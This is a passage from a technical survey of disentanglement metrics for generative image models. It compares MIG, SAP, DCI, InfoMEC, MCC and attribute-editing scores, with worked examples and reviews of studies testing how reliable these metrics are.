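The MIG value also depends on how mutual information is estimated. Chen and colleagues sampled codes with the encoder's noise for the entire data set. Locatello and colleagues used the encoder's mean for 10,000 images and sorted the values of each latent variable into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports a lower MIG with the noise than without it. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used 20 bins for dSprites but 50 for another data set. MIG values from different papers are comparable only if these choices match.

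Like MIG, the separated attribute predictability score (SAP) measures compactness. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, score how well each latent variable alone predicts each factor. For a continuous factor, the score is $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that a straight line through the latent variable explains. For a categorical factor, it is the balanced accuracy of classifying the factor with one or more thresholds on the latent variable. Latent variables that hardly vary get 0. SAP is the gap between the two highest scores for each factor, averaged over all factors. Kumar and colleagues note that a high SAP does not rule out one latent variable carrying two factors.

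For continuous factors, SAP detects only linear relationships. The earlier variable that stores a left, right or frontal view as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 has a normalised information of 1. But if the three views are equally common and their angles are −1, 1 and 0, its correlation with the angle is only 0.5, so its $R^2$ is 0.25. A code with only this variable would score 1 on MIG and 0.25 on SAP. SAP therefore comes closer to measuring whether a person could predict what a slider does.

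### Using the whole table

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, known as DCI: disentanglement, completeness (here called compactness) and informativeness. They train one predictor per factor to predict it from the entire code, and record how much the predictor relies on each latent variable. With a lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, the importance $R_{jk}$ of variable $j$ for factor $k$ is the size of the variable's weight. With a random forest, a collection of decision trees, $R_{jk}$ is the share of the trees' splits that use the variable.

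To score the disentanglement of one latent variable, they turn its importances into proportions and compute their entropy:

$$P_{jk}=\frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{k'}R_{jk'}},\qquad D_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}.$$

$D_j$ is 1 if the variable matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights proportional to each variable's total importance, so unused variables do not affect it:

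$$D=\sum_j\rho_jD_j,\qquad \rho_j=\frac{\sum_kR_{jk}}{\sum_{j',k}R_{j'k}}.$$

The compactness score does the same for each factor. It is 1 minus the entropy, with logarithms to base $L$, of the $L$ latent variables' proportions of the total importance in predicting that factor. A compactness of 1 means each factor's predictor uses only one variable.

Full compactness is not always possible. Eastwood and Williams note that a single variable with a bell-curve prior cannot accurately represent an angle that runs through a full circle, since 359 degrees and 0 degrees are only one degree apart. Their models spread this angle over several variables, some of which resembled its sine and cosine.

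Eastwood and Williams defined informativeness as prediction error, so 0 was the best score. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the error from 1, so 1 is the best score. It also measures how easily a predictor can extract the information in a code, separately from how much information the code contains. It trains predictors of increasing capacity, such as deeper trees, and gives a high score for ease of use if a simple predictor already does as well as a complex one. Autoencoders with 10 and 100 latent variables had almost the same informativeness on the photographs in MPI3D (0.99 and 1.0), but ease of use rose from 0.72 to 0.90 because simple predictors could use the longer code better.

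The choice of predictor affects all three DCI scores. On rendered teapots with five factors, switching from the lasso to the random forest raised the disentanglement score of the same code from an ordinary VAE from 0.67 to 0.86 and lowered its prediction error from 0.37 to 0.09.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, designed the InfoMEC scores to reduce this dependence. InfoM measures disentanglement (modularity), InfoE informativeness (explicitness) and InfoC compactness. The first and third start from the same normalised information $N_{jk}$ as MIG, but the estimate for continuous variables uses distances between neighbouring data points instead of bins. After removing inactive variables, Hsu and colleagues compute

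$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\frac1L\sum_j\frac{\max_kN_{jk}}{\sum_kN_{jk}}-\frac1K}{1-\frac1K}.$$

The inner ratio is the share of a variable's information that concerns its main factor. If the variable carries equal information about all $K$ factors, the ratio is $1/K$, which the rescaling maps to 0. InfoC applies the same formula to each factor's information across the latent variables, with $L$ in place of $K$. InfoE measures how much a linear predictor trained on the whole code reduces the uncertainty about each factor, where 1 means perfect prediction.

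If a code has more active variables than there are factors, it cannot score 1 on both InfoM and InfoC. A perfect InfoM requires each variable to carry only one factor, so at least two variables must share a factor, which lowers InfoC. Hsu and colleagues found such a gap between the scores on Shapes3D. Their autoencoder, which restricts each latent variable to ten learned values, scored 0.95 on InfoM and 0.55 on InfoC, while the beta-TCVAE scored 0.61 and 0.62. All the autoencoders in the comparison reconstructed the images almost perfectly, so the gain in disentanglement did not come from accepting blurrier images.

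### Two codes that MIG and DCI rank in opposite orders

Suppose two codes describe the same two factors, A and B. The entries are the normalised information $N_{jk}$, which also serves as the importance $R_{jk}$ here, so no trained predictor is needed.

| Code | Latent variable | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | First | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code 1 | Second | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code 1 | Third | 0 | 0.9 |
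| Code 2 | First | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Code 2 | Second | 0.2 | 0.8 |

MIG compares the latent variables for each factor, reading down the columns:

$$\text{MIG}_1=\frac{(0.6-0.6)+(0.9-0)}{2}=0.45,\qquad \text{MIG}_2=\frac{(0.8-0.2)+(0.8-0.2)}{2}=0.60.$$

DCI disentanglement compares the factors for each latent variable, reading along the rows. In Code 1, every variable carries one factor, so every $D_j$ is 1 and the weighted average is 1.00 whatever the weights. In Code 2, each variable divides its importance 0.8 to 0.2, which gives

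$$D_j=1+0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 1-0.72=0.28.$$

Both variables have the same score, so the average is also 0.28. Code 1's MIG score for factor A is zero because two variables encode it equally, even though neither encodes factor B. In Code 2, each factor has a clear best variable, but both variables encode a mix of the two factors.

| Score | Property | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
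| MIG | Compactness, with informativeness | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| DCI disentanglement | Disentanglement | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| DCI completeness | Compactness | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| InfoM | Disentanglement | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| InfoC | Compactness | 0.63 | 0.60 |

DCI completeness is also computed down the columns, yet it scores Code 1 higher, so the direction of reading explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from the formula. When a factor is split evenly between two variables, the gap is always zero, but the entropy formula gives factor A a score of 0.37 because the third variable carries none of it. The entropy formula also penalizes small leaks heavily, so a share of 0.2 on the wrong factor lowers a Code 2 variable's score by almost three quarters. InfoC uses a simple ratio and gives the two codes nearly equal scores.

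Unused variables can also affect the score. Adding a third variable that carries no information to Code 2 would raise its DCI completeness from 0.28 to 0.54, because the logarithm's base is the number of variables. InfoMEC avoids this by removing inactive variables first.

None of the five scores measures how well the whole code predicts factor A. The two variables in Code 1 might carry the same information about the factor, leaving 0.4 of it unrecorded, or they might carry different information that together determines it completely. An informativeness score would distinguish these cases because it uses all the variables at once.

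Someone who wants to change one property at a time would probably prefer Code 1, if the decoder preserves the separation, though changing A might require moving two sliders together. Hsu and colleagues likewise rank disentanglement first and compactness last.

A trained model can also look almost perfect on some disentanglement scores and much worse on another. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion autoencoders, in which an encoder's code guides a diffusion model. Over ten runs on Shapes3D, one version averaged 0.93 on DCI disentanglement, 0.97 on the FactorVAE score and 0.40 on MIG. Changing how training weighted the noise levels had raised MIG from 0.22 to 0.40, but the FactorVAE score only from 0.92 to 0.97.

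### Matching latent variables to the true factors

Identifiability research studies when a training method provably recovers the factors that generated the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them. Its usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). As Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe it, the experimenter computes the correlation between every latent variable and every factor, then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. If $\pi(k)$ is the latent variable matched with factor $k$,

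$$\text{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\operatorname{corr}(z_{\pi(k)},v_k)\big|.$$

With Pearson correlation, an MCC of 1 means that each factor has its own latent variable and is linearly related to it. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, the relationship only has to be monotonic. MCC combines disentanglement and informativeness because, if the factors are independent, mixing them in one variable or losing information about them lowers the correlation. It does not measure compactness when there are spare variables, since an extra copy of a factor stays unmatched and does not lower the score.

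Intermediate values of MCC can overstate how disentangled a code is. If a code rotates two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees, every correlation between a code dimension and a factor has magnitude 0.71, so MCC is also 0.71, but MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement are all 0. Joshi and colleagues also show that MCC can be close to 1 for an entangled code when the factors are correlated.

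Papers use the same name for different formulas. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) matches each concept to the variable most correlated with it in one set of data, then measures that correlation in another set where the concepts are uncorrelated. Two concepts can be matched to the same variable. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a small neural network on each pair of latent variable and factor, takes the best $R^2$ for each factor, and averages these values across factors. The rotated code would score about 0.5 on this version if the factors were normally distributed.

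Some theorems guarantee only that the code recovers the factors up to a mixture. MCC is too strict for these cases, so researchers instead predict the factors from the whole code and report $R^2$, which would be 1 for the rotated code. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory concerns individual factors and $R^2$ where it concerns groups of them.

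### Models without an encoder and data without labels

All of these scores need labelled factors and an encoder, but their other requirements differ.

| Score | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | Batches of images that share one factor value |
| MIG | An estimate of mutual information for each pair of variable and factor |
| SAP | A fitted line or thresholds for each pair |
| DCI | A trained predictor for each factor that reports importances |
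| InfoMEC | Estimates of mutual information and a linear predictor for each factor |
| MCC | Correlations for each pair and a matching procedure |

Basic GANs lack an encoder, but InfoGAN, a 2016 variant, trains a second network to recover the code from each generated image, and this network can serve as the encoder. Eastwood and Williams scored InfoGAN this way on the teapot images. With the random forest, its disentanglement was 0.91, close to the beta-VAE's 0.90, and its compactness was 0.87, higher than the beta-VAE's 0.76. For a GAN trained without such a network, an experimenter can generate images from known codes and then train an encoder on those pairs. In both cases the score also reflects the encoder's mistakes, especially if the encoder learned from generated images that look different from the labelled test images.

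Diffusion and flow models need a similar addition, because their starting noise has no short code to score. The diffusion autoencoders of Rasal and colleagues include an encoder for this purpose. In *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026) split the starting point of a flow model into a structured code and ordinary noise, and train an encoder to infer the code from an image.

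On CelebA, where the labels are incomplete, Kumar and colleagues computed SAP from the labelled attributes. A later score, TAD, adapts SAP's top-two gap to yes-or-no attributes. When there are no labels, researchers usually inspect latent traversals, rows of images in which one latent variable changes and the rest stay fixed. Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for spotting failures but too subjective and slow for comparing methods, since someone would have to examine many images from many training runs.

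Label-free scores are meant to replace this inspection with a number. Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, assume that VAEs whose settings produce disentanglement should train similarly from different random starts. They train several networks with the same settings, record how each decoder responds to a fixed set of images throughout training, and compute a statistical distance between the records. A small average distance counts as a sign of disentanglement. On dSprites, with 25 runs per setting, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the MIG ranking and 0.60 with the FactorVAE ranking, where 1 is full agreement.

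The method takes a lot of compute, and it scores a group of settings instead of a single trained model. Agreement between runs shows only that training favours certain coordinates. If hair colour and age are correlated in the data, every run might learn the same mixture of the two, and the method would score that consistency as disentanglement.

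## Whether disentanglement scores can be trusted

Testing a disentanglement score requires a code whose quality is already known. Joshi and colleagues built such codes directly from lists of factor values, without images or trained networks, so any wrong result had to come from the score. Most of their tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. They focused on MCC, DCI disentanglement and $R^2$, three scores common in identifiability research. $R^2$ measures how well a predictor recovers the factors from the whole code. They also reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

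### Correlated factors and missing factors

When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC gave entangled codes scores of up to 0.97. Suppose that each of two latent variables records its own factor plus half of the other one:

$$z_1=v_1+\tfrac12 v_2,\qquad z_2=\tfrac12 v_1+v_2.$$

If the factors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive gives

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1+\rho/2}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}.$$

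The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can be higher when factors are correlated, even if the learned variables mix them just as much. For the same mixture, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. If nearly everyone with grey hair in a data set is old, for example, a variable that blends age and hair colour correlates closely with both.

The direction of the error depends on how the code mixes the factors. In the earlier code that rotates two factors by 45 degrees, one variable is the difference between the factors, which almost cancels out when they rise and fall together. MCC for that code falls from 0.71 to 0.60 as the correlation between the factors rises from 0 to 0.9.

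MIG can fall when factors are correlated, even if the code is perfect. With five or more factors, it dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. If age and hair colour share information, the variable for hair colour also carries information about age, and MIG subtracts that information from the score for age. DCI disentanglement distinguished perfect codes from mixed ones better than MCC did, but it fell close to 0 after only moderate mixing, so a moderately mixed code could score as badly as a useless one.

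Correlation did not affect $R^2$, because a predictor given the whole code can undo the mixing. For the same reason, $R^2$ cannot detect entanglement.

In another test, the codes kept some of ten factors perfectly and left out the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because it was averaged over matched pairs and the missing factors had no match. DCI disentanglement has a similar weakness. Suppose a face code records only head angle, one of ten factors. Its one variable matters for only that factor, so the variable's disentanglement is 1. The code contains nothing that helps predict the other nine factors, so they add no importance and don't affect the weighted average. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 in this situation as the sample grows.

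Their measurements are less consistent than the proof. One plot shows perfect DCI disentanglement with nine of ten factors lost, while another shows the score falling steadily as factors are lost. The score may fall because a predictor trained on a limited sample picks up chance patterns, which give a latent variable some importance for factors it doesn't encode.

$R^2$ falls when a code omits independent factors. If the code keeps three out of ten, $R^2$ is about 0.3. $R^2$ does not fall when the missing factor is redundant because another factor in the code determines it. Sometimes several factors together make another redundant. In an electric circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that records current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. But in tests with a relationship of this kind, the predictor did not learn the relationship, and $R^2$ fell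 as if the code had lost information.

### Random codes and codes with too many variables

A code of random numbers should score 0. MCC gave such codes about 0.3 when there were a tenth as many latent variables as samples, 0.83 when there were half as many, and 0.95 when the numbers were equal. MCC looks for the best match for each factor, and among many random variables one will usually correlate with the factor by chance. For $m$ variables and $n$ samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that the score of a random code is at least about

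$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

They conclude that MCC is unreliable once the ratio of variables to samples exceeds about 0.1. But in their own formula, the number of samples matters much more than the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, the formula predicts an MCC of 0.48 from chance alone for 10 variables and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 variables and 8,192 samples. It predicts 0.02 for 10 variables and 10,000 images, the numbers that Locatello and colleagues used to compute MIG. The formula understates the scores observed in small samples, but it suggests that chance matches are a minor problem for the usual tests on dSprites or Shapes3D.

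$R^2$ stayed near 0 for random codes because it was measured on samples the predictor had not seen in training. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when there were few samples.

Large codes cause a different problem for DCI, and more data would not solve it. When every latent variable was a linear mixture of the five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many variables as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. This is probably because a few of the 50 mixtures happen to consist mostly of one factor. The predictors can rely on these and ignore the others, which then have little weight in the average.

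MCC can instead be too low when a code spreads each factor over several variables without mixing it with others, because MCC can match only one variable to each factor. It fell from about 0.85 with two variables per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although every factor remained fully recoverable. $R^2$ fell sharply for some large codes with nonlinear variables. Joshi and colleagues found no score that was reliable for every type of oversized code.

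### Copied factors, noise and bins

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues ran similar tests on a wider range of scores in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022). In one experiment, every latent variable carried only one factor, but each factor appeared in several variables. They computed DCI with a random forest.

| How the code stores each factor | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | DCI compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
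| Two identical copies | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Four identical copies | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sine and cosine of an angle | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

MIG and SAP compare only the two best variables for each factor, so they give two copies and four copies the same score. SAP gives 0.6 for the sine and cosine because a linear fit predicts the angle fairly well from the sine but not at all from the cosine. All three codes are perfectly disentangled, but someone who reads a MIG of 0 as a sign of entanglement would reject them.

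The choice of predictor also changed the DCI scores. With a lasso instead of a random forest, the copied codes got a perfect compactness score of 1.0, because the lasso uses one copy and discards the others. The lasso version also scored a code of pure noise above 0.3 on both disentanglement and compactness.

Scores computed by holding one factor fixed at a time overstated disentanglement in a test by Carbonneau and colleagues, who gradually mixed each latent variable with a neighbouring factor until it contained equal amounts of both. Higgins and colleagues' beta-VAE score remained perfect throughout because its classifier could still identify the fixed factor from the two variables that changed least. The FactorVAE score also stayed high. This weakness may help explain why the diffusion autoencoder of Rasal and colleagues scored so much higher on FactorVAE than on MIG.

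Small amounts of noise lower MIG by pushing values into neighbouring bins. Unevenly spread values can also lower scores, even without noise. When a latent variable always increased with its factor, but along a steep curve, most samples fell into the middle bins and several scores dropped, although the code was perfectly disentangled.

Most scores stayed at their maximum when Carbonneau and colleagues measured only some of the eight factors in a perfect code, which is encouraging for data sets with incomplete labels, such as CelebA. But each unmeasured factor had its own latent variable, so the experiment did not test what happens when an unlabelled factor is mixed into the variable for a labelled one.

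Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round score, although it was by far the slowest to compute. Their gradual-mixing test used as many latent variables as factors, so it could not reveal the score inflation that Joshi and colleagues later found in large mixed codes.

### Information that only appears when variables are combined

In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) object that most scores assign each factor its best latent variable separately, so the same variable can be assigned to two factors.

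In their example, the images show squares and circles that are either blue or yellow. The first latent variable is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle and random for the other two combinations, so it matches colour and shape 75 per cent of the time each. The second variable is noise. MIG is 0.19 for both factors, since the first variable carries 0.19 bits of information about each and the second carries none.

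Now suppose that the second variable improves and matches the shape 70 per cent of the time. It then carries 0.12 bits about shape, so the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07 and the average MIG falls to 0.13. By a similar calculation, SAP falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Mahon and colleagues consider these drops a mistake, because the code has moved closer to having one variable for colour and another for shape. A defender of MIG could answer that it measures compactness and that shape now appears in two variables instead of one, but training could still improve a code while its MIG falls.

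They also object that most scores measure latent variables one at a time. Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1 at random, and a shape is a square when they are equal and a circle when they differ. Neither variable alone contains information about the shape, but together they determine it. If a third variable also records the shape, MIG can give the same score as if only that variable recorded it.

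Mahon and colleagues tested trained models for such hidden information. They assigned a different latent variable to each factor and measured how well that variable alone predicted the factor. They then trained a small neural network to predict the factor from all the latent variables, and another to predict it from all but the assigned one.

For a beta-VAE on Shapes3D, the assigned variable alone had an average accuracy of 19.9 per cent after adjusting for guessing, while the whole code reached 99.8 per cent. Removing the assigned variable lowered accuracy by only 8.0 percentage points. The beta-TCVAE had almost the same results. For PartedVAE, a model that divides its code into separate parts, removing the assigned variable lowered accuracy by 60.2 points.

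A small loss after removal can mean either that the factor is entangled or that the model holds a second copy of it. But if the beta-VAE had stored copies, the assigned variable should have predicted its factor well. The gap between 19.9 and 99.8 per cent suggests that most of the information was spread over several variables.

Mahon and colleagues also checked which scores predict a practical benefit. They left one combination of shape and size out of the training data and tested whether a classifier could recognise both properties from the codes of images with that combination. On Shapes3D, after adjusting for guessing, the classifier recognised both in 6 to 30 per cent of cases across six types of model, compared with 89 to 100 per cent when the researchers chose the test images at random. On dSprites and MPI3D, accuracy on the left-out combinations was close to zero.

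| Score | Correlation with accuracy, all three data sets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the assigned variable | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Loss after removing it | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The correlations are based on 18 pairings of model and data set, and those for Shapes3D alone are based on only six models. Since accuracy was near zero on two of the three data sets, the first column partly reflects differences between data sets. The evidence that the new scores are better is therefore limited, but all the scores were at least somewhat related to performance on unfamiliar combinations.

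### Models that change places when the score changes

These weaknesses would matter less if all the scores ranked trained models in the same order, but they did not when Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, compared entropy-ordered flows with four VAEs on Shapes3D. Entropy-ordered flows are normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose codes contain as many numbers as the image. They are trained with an added penalty, with weight λ, that encourages the latent variables to change the image in perpendicular directions.

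| Model | MIG | Rank | DCI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnnealedVAE | 0.35 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.31 | 2 | 0.42 | 2 |
| beta-VAE | 0.22 | 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 6 | 0.14 | 6 |

AnnealedVAE, Burgess and colleagues' method of gradually relaxing the limit on the rate, ranks first on MIG and fifth on DCI, while the flow with λ = 1 ranks fifth on MIG and first on DCI. The differences in score are much larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.03 or less for both models. The rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.03, so a model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. On dSprites, however, the two scores put the same six models in nearly the same order.

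If the DCI figures measure disentanglement, the size of the flow's code may explain the reversal. A flow for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 latent variables, and the same factor could appear in several of them, which would lower MIG but not DCI disentanglement. The high DCI score could mean that the flow separates factors well without being compact, or it could partly result from the inflation that Joshi and colleagues found in large codes. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

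Carbonneau and colleagues found similar disagreement within one family of models. They trained 36 beta-VAEs with different penalties and code sizes on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys. Rankings based on different scores often agreed only weakly, and some were in roughly opposite orders. Even scores for the same property could lead a researcher to choose different models.

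Locatello and colleagues investigated why disentanglement scores disagree by separating two steps of the calculation. Scores such as MIG, SAP and DCI are calculated by first building a table of how strongly each latent variable relates to each factor, then reducing the table to one number. The researchers combined one score's table with another's formula, for example by applying DCI's formula to MIG's table of mutual information. They found that both steps caused systematic differences between scores.

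### Random seeds and the choice of a model

Locatello and colleagues also studied how much a score depends on the training method. They trained six kinds of VAE on eight data sets, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 14,400 models. All had ten latent variables and the same architecture, so differences in network design could not favour one method.

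Random seeds and penalty strengths seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so when a paper compares the best run of a new method with a single run of an older one, any difference in their scores may be due to luck. Repeating both methods with many seeds would show how far their scores overlap.

Even when training happens to produce a good code, someone still has to recognise it. Without labels, the researchers could not pick out the good models by reusing settings that had worked well on another data set.

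The training penalty is not a reliable substitute for labels. It acts on the code with the encoder's noise, while most scores use only the mean, so low total correlation during training does not guarantee that the variables scored later are independent. In the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, heavier penalties lowered the total correlation of the noisy codes but substantially raised that of the means, possibly because the means of nearly unused variables still move together slightly and the noise hides these movements.

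### Whether people understand codes with high scores

None of these tests involves a person trying to use a code. In the image-matching experiment by Ross and colleagues, people's success on dSprites ranked the models in the same order as disentanglement scores. However, the experiment compared only three models, and the best and worst differed greatly. The result supports using scores to tell a clearly disentangled code from a clearly entangled one, but it cannot show whether people would notice a difference between 0.42 and 0.52 on DCI.

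In the task, participants use the model's controls to change a starting image into a target image. The model generates both images from random codes. All the controls are available at once, and the screen shows the remaining distance after every change. The program records each move, so the researchers can measure how directly people reach the target as well as whether they succeed. They also observed smaller groups who described their thinking aloud, to check whether good performance reflected real understanding.

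Ross and colleagues compared this interactive task with a simpler one, in which participants guessed the value of one hidden latent variable after seeing how images changed as it varied. The images resembled the latent traversals that papers often present as evidence of disentanglement. The interactive task distinguished entangled from disentangled models much more reliably, both on dSprites and on a set of curves that combined a straight line with a wave. The researchers deliberately left features they considered important, such as immediate feedback, out of the simpler task, so the comparison favours their own design. It still suggests that understanding each variable in isolation is different from being able to use them together.

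They also ran the interactive task on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits without known factors. They report that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also made models easier to use on these real images. This is the more useful result for photographs, because most disentanglement scores can't be computed in full on them.

The task does not measure image quality, because the targets come from the model itself. A generator that could draw only one blurred face would match every target immediately. A penalty that removes detail could therefore make a model easier to operate by leaving less to adjust. To study the trade-off, researchers would need to report image quality, or the amount of information in the code, alongside people's success at the task.

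### What the scores can still be used for

The scores work best on data with known, independent factors. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI disentanglement and $R^2$ reliable when the code also has exactly as many latent variables as factors. The standard versions of dSprites and Shapes3D have known, independent factors. Most trained codes have more latent variables than factors, but researchers can remove the inactive ones before computing a score.

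Disentanglement scores are safer to compare within one type of model than between different types, such as a VAE and a flow. If a researcher trains the same network with and without a disentangling penalty and computes the scores in the same way, many of the distortions will affect both results alike. Some may still affect them differently, because a strong penalty can switch off latent variables, which changes the effective size of the code.

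Several additions that take little extra work would make a reported score easier to interpret. Scoring a random code of the same size shows how much of the score could arise by chance. An informativeness score reveals missing factors that DCI disentanglement may overlook, and the removal test of Mahon and colleagues can detect information that several variables carry jointly. Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend measuring each property separately, repeating the calculation and reporting results for each factor. Results for each factor are useful because an average of 0.8 across five factors could mean that all five are fairly well separated, or that four are perfectly separated and the fifth is missing.

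With photographs, disentanglement scores are more useful for finding faults than for ranking good models. If the whole latent code cannot predict hair colour, no single variable in it can control hair colour properly. If the code predicts hair colour just as well after the supposed hair-colour variable is removed, a researcher should look for that information in the other variables before saying that the removed one controls hair colour.

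## How attribute control and image quality are scored

The disentanglement scores described so far do not test the decoder, but someone who moves a hair-colour slider needs to know whether the hair changes colour and what else changes with it. A study of the trade-off also needs a measure of image quality.

### TAD: how well single variables detect attributes

*NashAE* (Yeats, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Total AUROC Difference (TAD) for photographs with yes-or-no labels, such as those in CelebA. AUROC measures how well a latent variable detects an attribute. For the attribute "smiling", it is the probability that the variable is higher for a random smiling face than for a random unsmiling one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the variable is usually lower for smiling faces, the calculation reverses the variable's direction.

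To compute TAD, an experimenter encodes several thousand photographs and finds the AUROC of every latent variable for every attribute. If $a_{1,k}$ and $a_{2,k}$ are the highest and second-highest values for attribute $k$, then

$$\text{TAD}=\sum_k\,(a_{1,k}-a_{2,k}).$$

Yeats and colleagues leave out attributes that another attribute largely predicts, such as wearing lipstick, which is closely tied to gender in CelebA. They also count an attribute only if the variable that best predicts it reaches an AUROC of 0.75. This cutoff can make the score jump. If the second-best variable is at 0.5, raising the best one from 0.74 to 0.75 adds 0.25 to the total.

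Each attribute can add at most 0.5, and the total depends on how many attributes are counted. A TAD of 0.9 could come from two attributes with almost perfect separation or from nine with a gap of 0.1 each, so the number of attributes should appear beside the score. NashAE, an autoencoder that Yeats and colleagues trained to make each latent variable hard to predict from the others, had a TAD of 0.54 with five attributes. A plain autoencoder detected slightly more attributes on average (5.3), but its TAD was only 0.24 because several variables detected the same attribute.

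Like SAP, TAD measures compactness, and one variable could be the best detector of several attributes. It doesn't test edits. When Yeats and colleagues changed the best detector of an attribute in the plain autoencoder, the image sometimes hardly changed or developed odd artefacts. They suggest that other variables held the same information, so changing one produced a combination the decoder had not been trained on.

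### Steerability: whether an edit adds the attribute

Steerability measures how often an edit adds a target concept, such as smiling, to a generated image. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) collect 5,000 latent codes for each concept, choosing codes whose images lack it according to a classifier (a probability below 0.5). They then apply the edit, generate the new images and report the percentage that the classifier now assigns to the concept.

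An edit counts as a success if it raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.51, but as a failure if it raises it from 0.01 to 0.49. The score also doesn't measure unwanted changes. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that an edit meant to add a smile could also change the hair colour and still count as a success.

An edit can also change the classifier's output without changing what a person would see. Some of the edits that Kulkarni and colleagues tested use a technique from adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network misclassify its input. The technique searches for a small change to the generator's internal code that makes a concept-predicting network output the target concept. Kulkarni and colleagues compute steerability with a separate, more accurate classifier, so such errors are less likely to count as successes, though classifiers trained on similar photographs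 can make similar mistakes.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk therefore judged the images as well. They saw ten at a time, with edited and unedited images mixed together, and clicked on those that showed the concept. The study used about 100 images for each concept and method, and three workers judged each set of ten. The table gives the percentage of edited images that showed the target concept. The bottleneck and the controller are two small networks added to a finished generator.

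| Method | Smiling: classifier | Smiling: people | Female: classifier | Female: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, direct edit | 65.9 | 77.3 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Bottleneck, edit found by search | 76.6 | 78.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Controller, edit found by search | 77.4 | 77.4 | 26.9 | 19.9 |

People found smiles in at least as many images as the classifier did. The largest shortfall was seven percentage points, for adding "female" with the controller, and with so few images that gap could be due to chance. These results suggest that the search did not mainly fool the classifier, since people would then have found the concept in far fewer images than the classifier did. The classifier's clearer error was missing some smiles that people recognised after direct edits. The check covered only two easily recognised concepts and did not test whether anything else in the face had changed.

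When Kulkarni and colleagues let the search make larger changes, steerability increased but image quality, measured by FID, got worse. A steerability score is therefore hard to interpret without the FID of the edited images.

### Attribute dependency: what else an edit changes

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) proposed attribute dependency (AD) to measure unwanted changes. They use one classifier for each attribute and record its logit, the raw output before conversion to a probability. They take generated faces that show little of the target attribute, such as grey hair, and adjust the strength of each edit until that attribute's logit has changed by a set amount. This makes editing methods comparable, because a method could otherwise appear precise simply by changing very little.

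They then measure how far the logit $l_i$ of every other attribute moved, relative to its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a large set of generated images. With $k$ other attributes,

$$\text{mean-AD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1k\sum_{i}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma_i}\right],\qquad \text{max-AD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma_i}\right].$$

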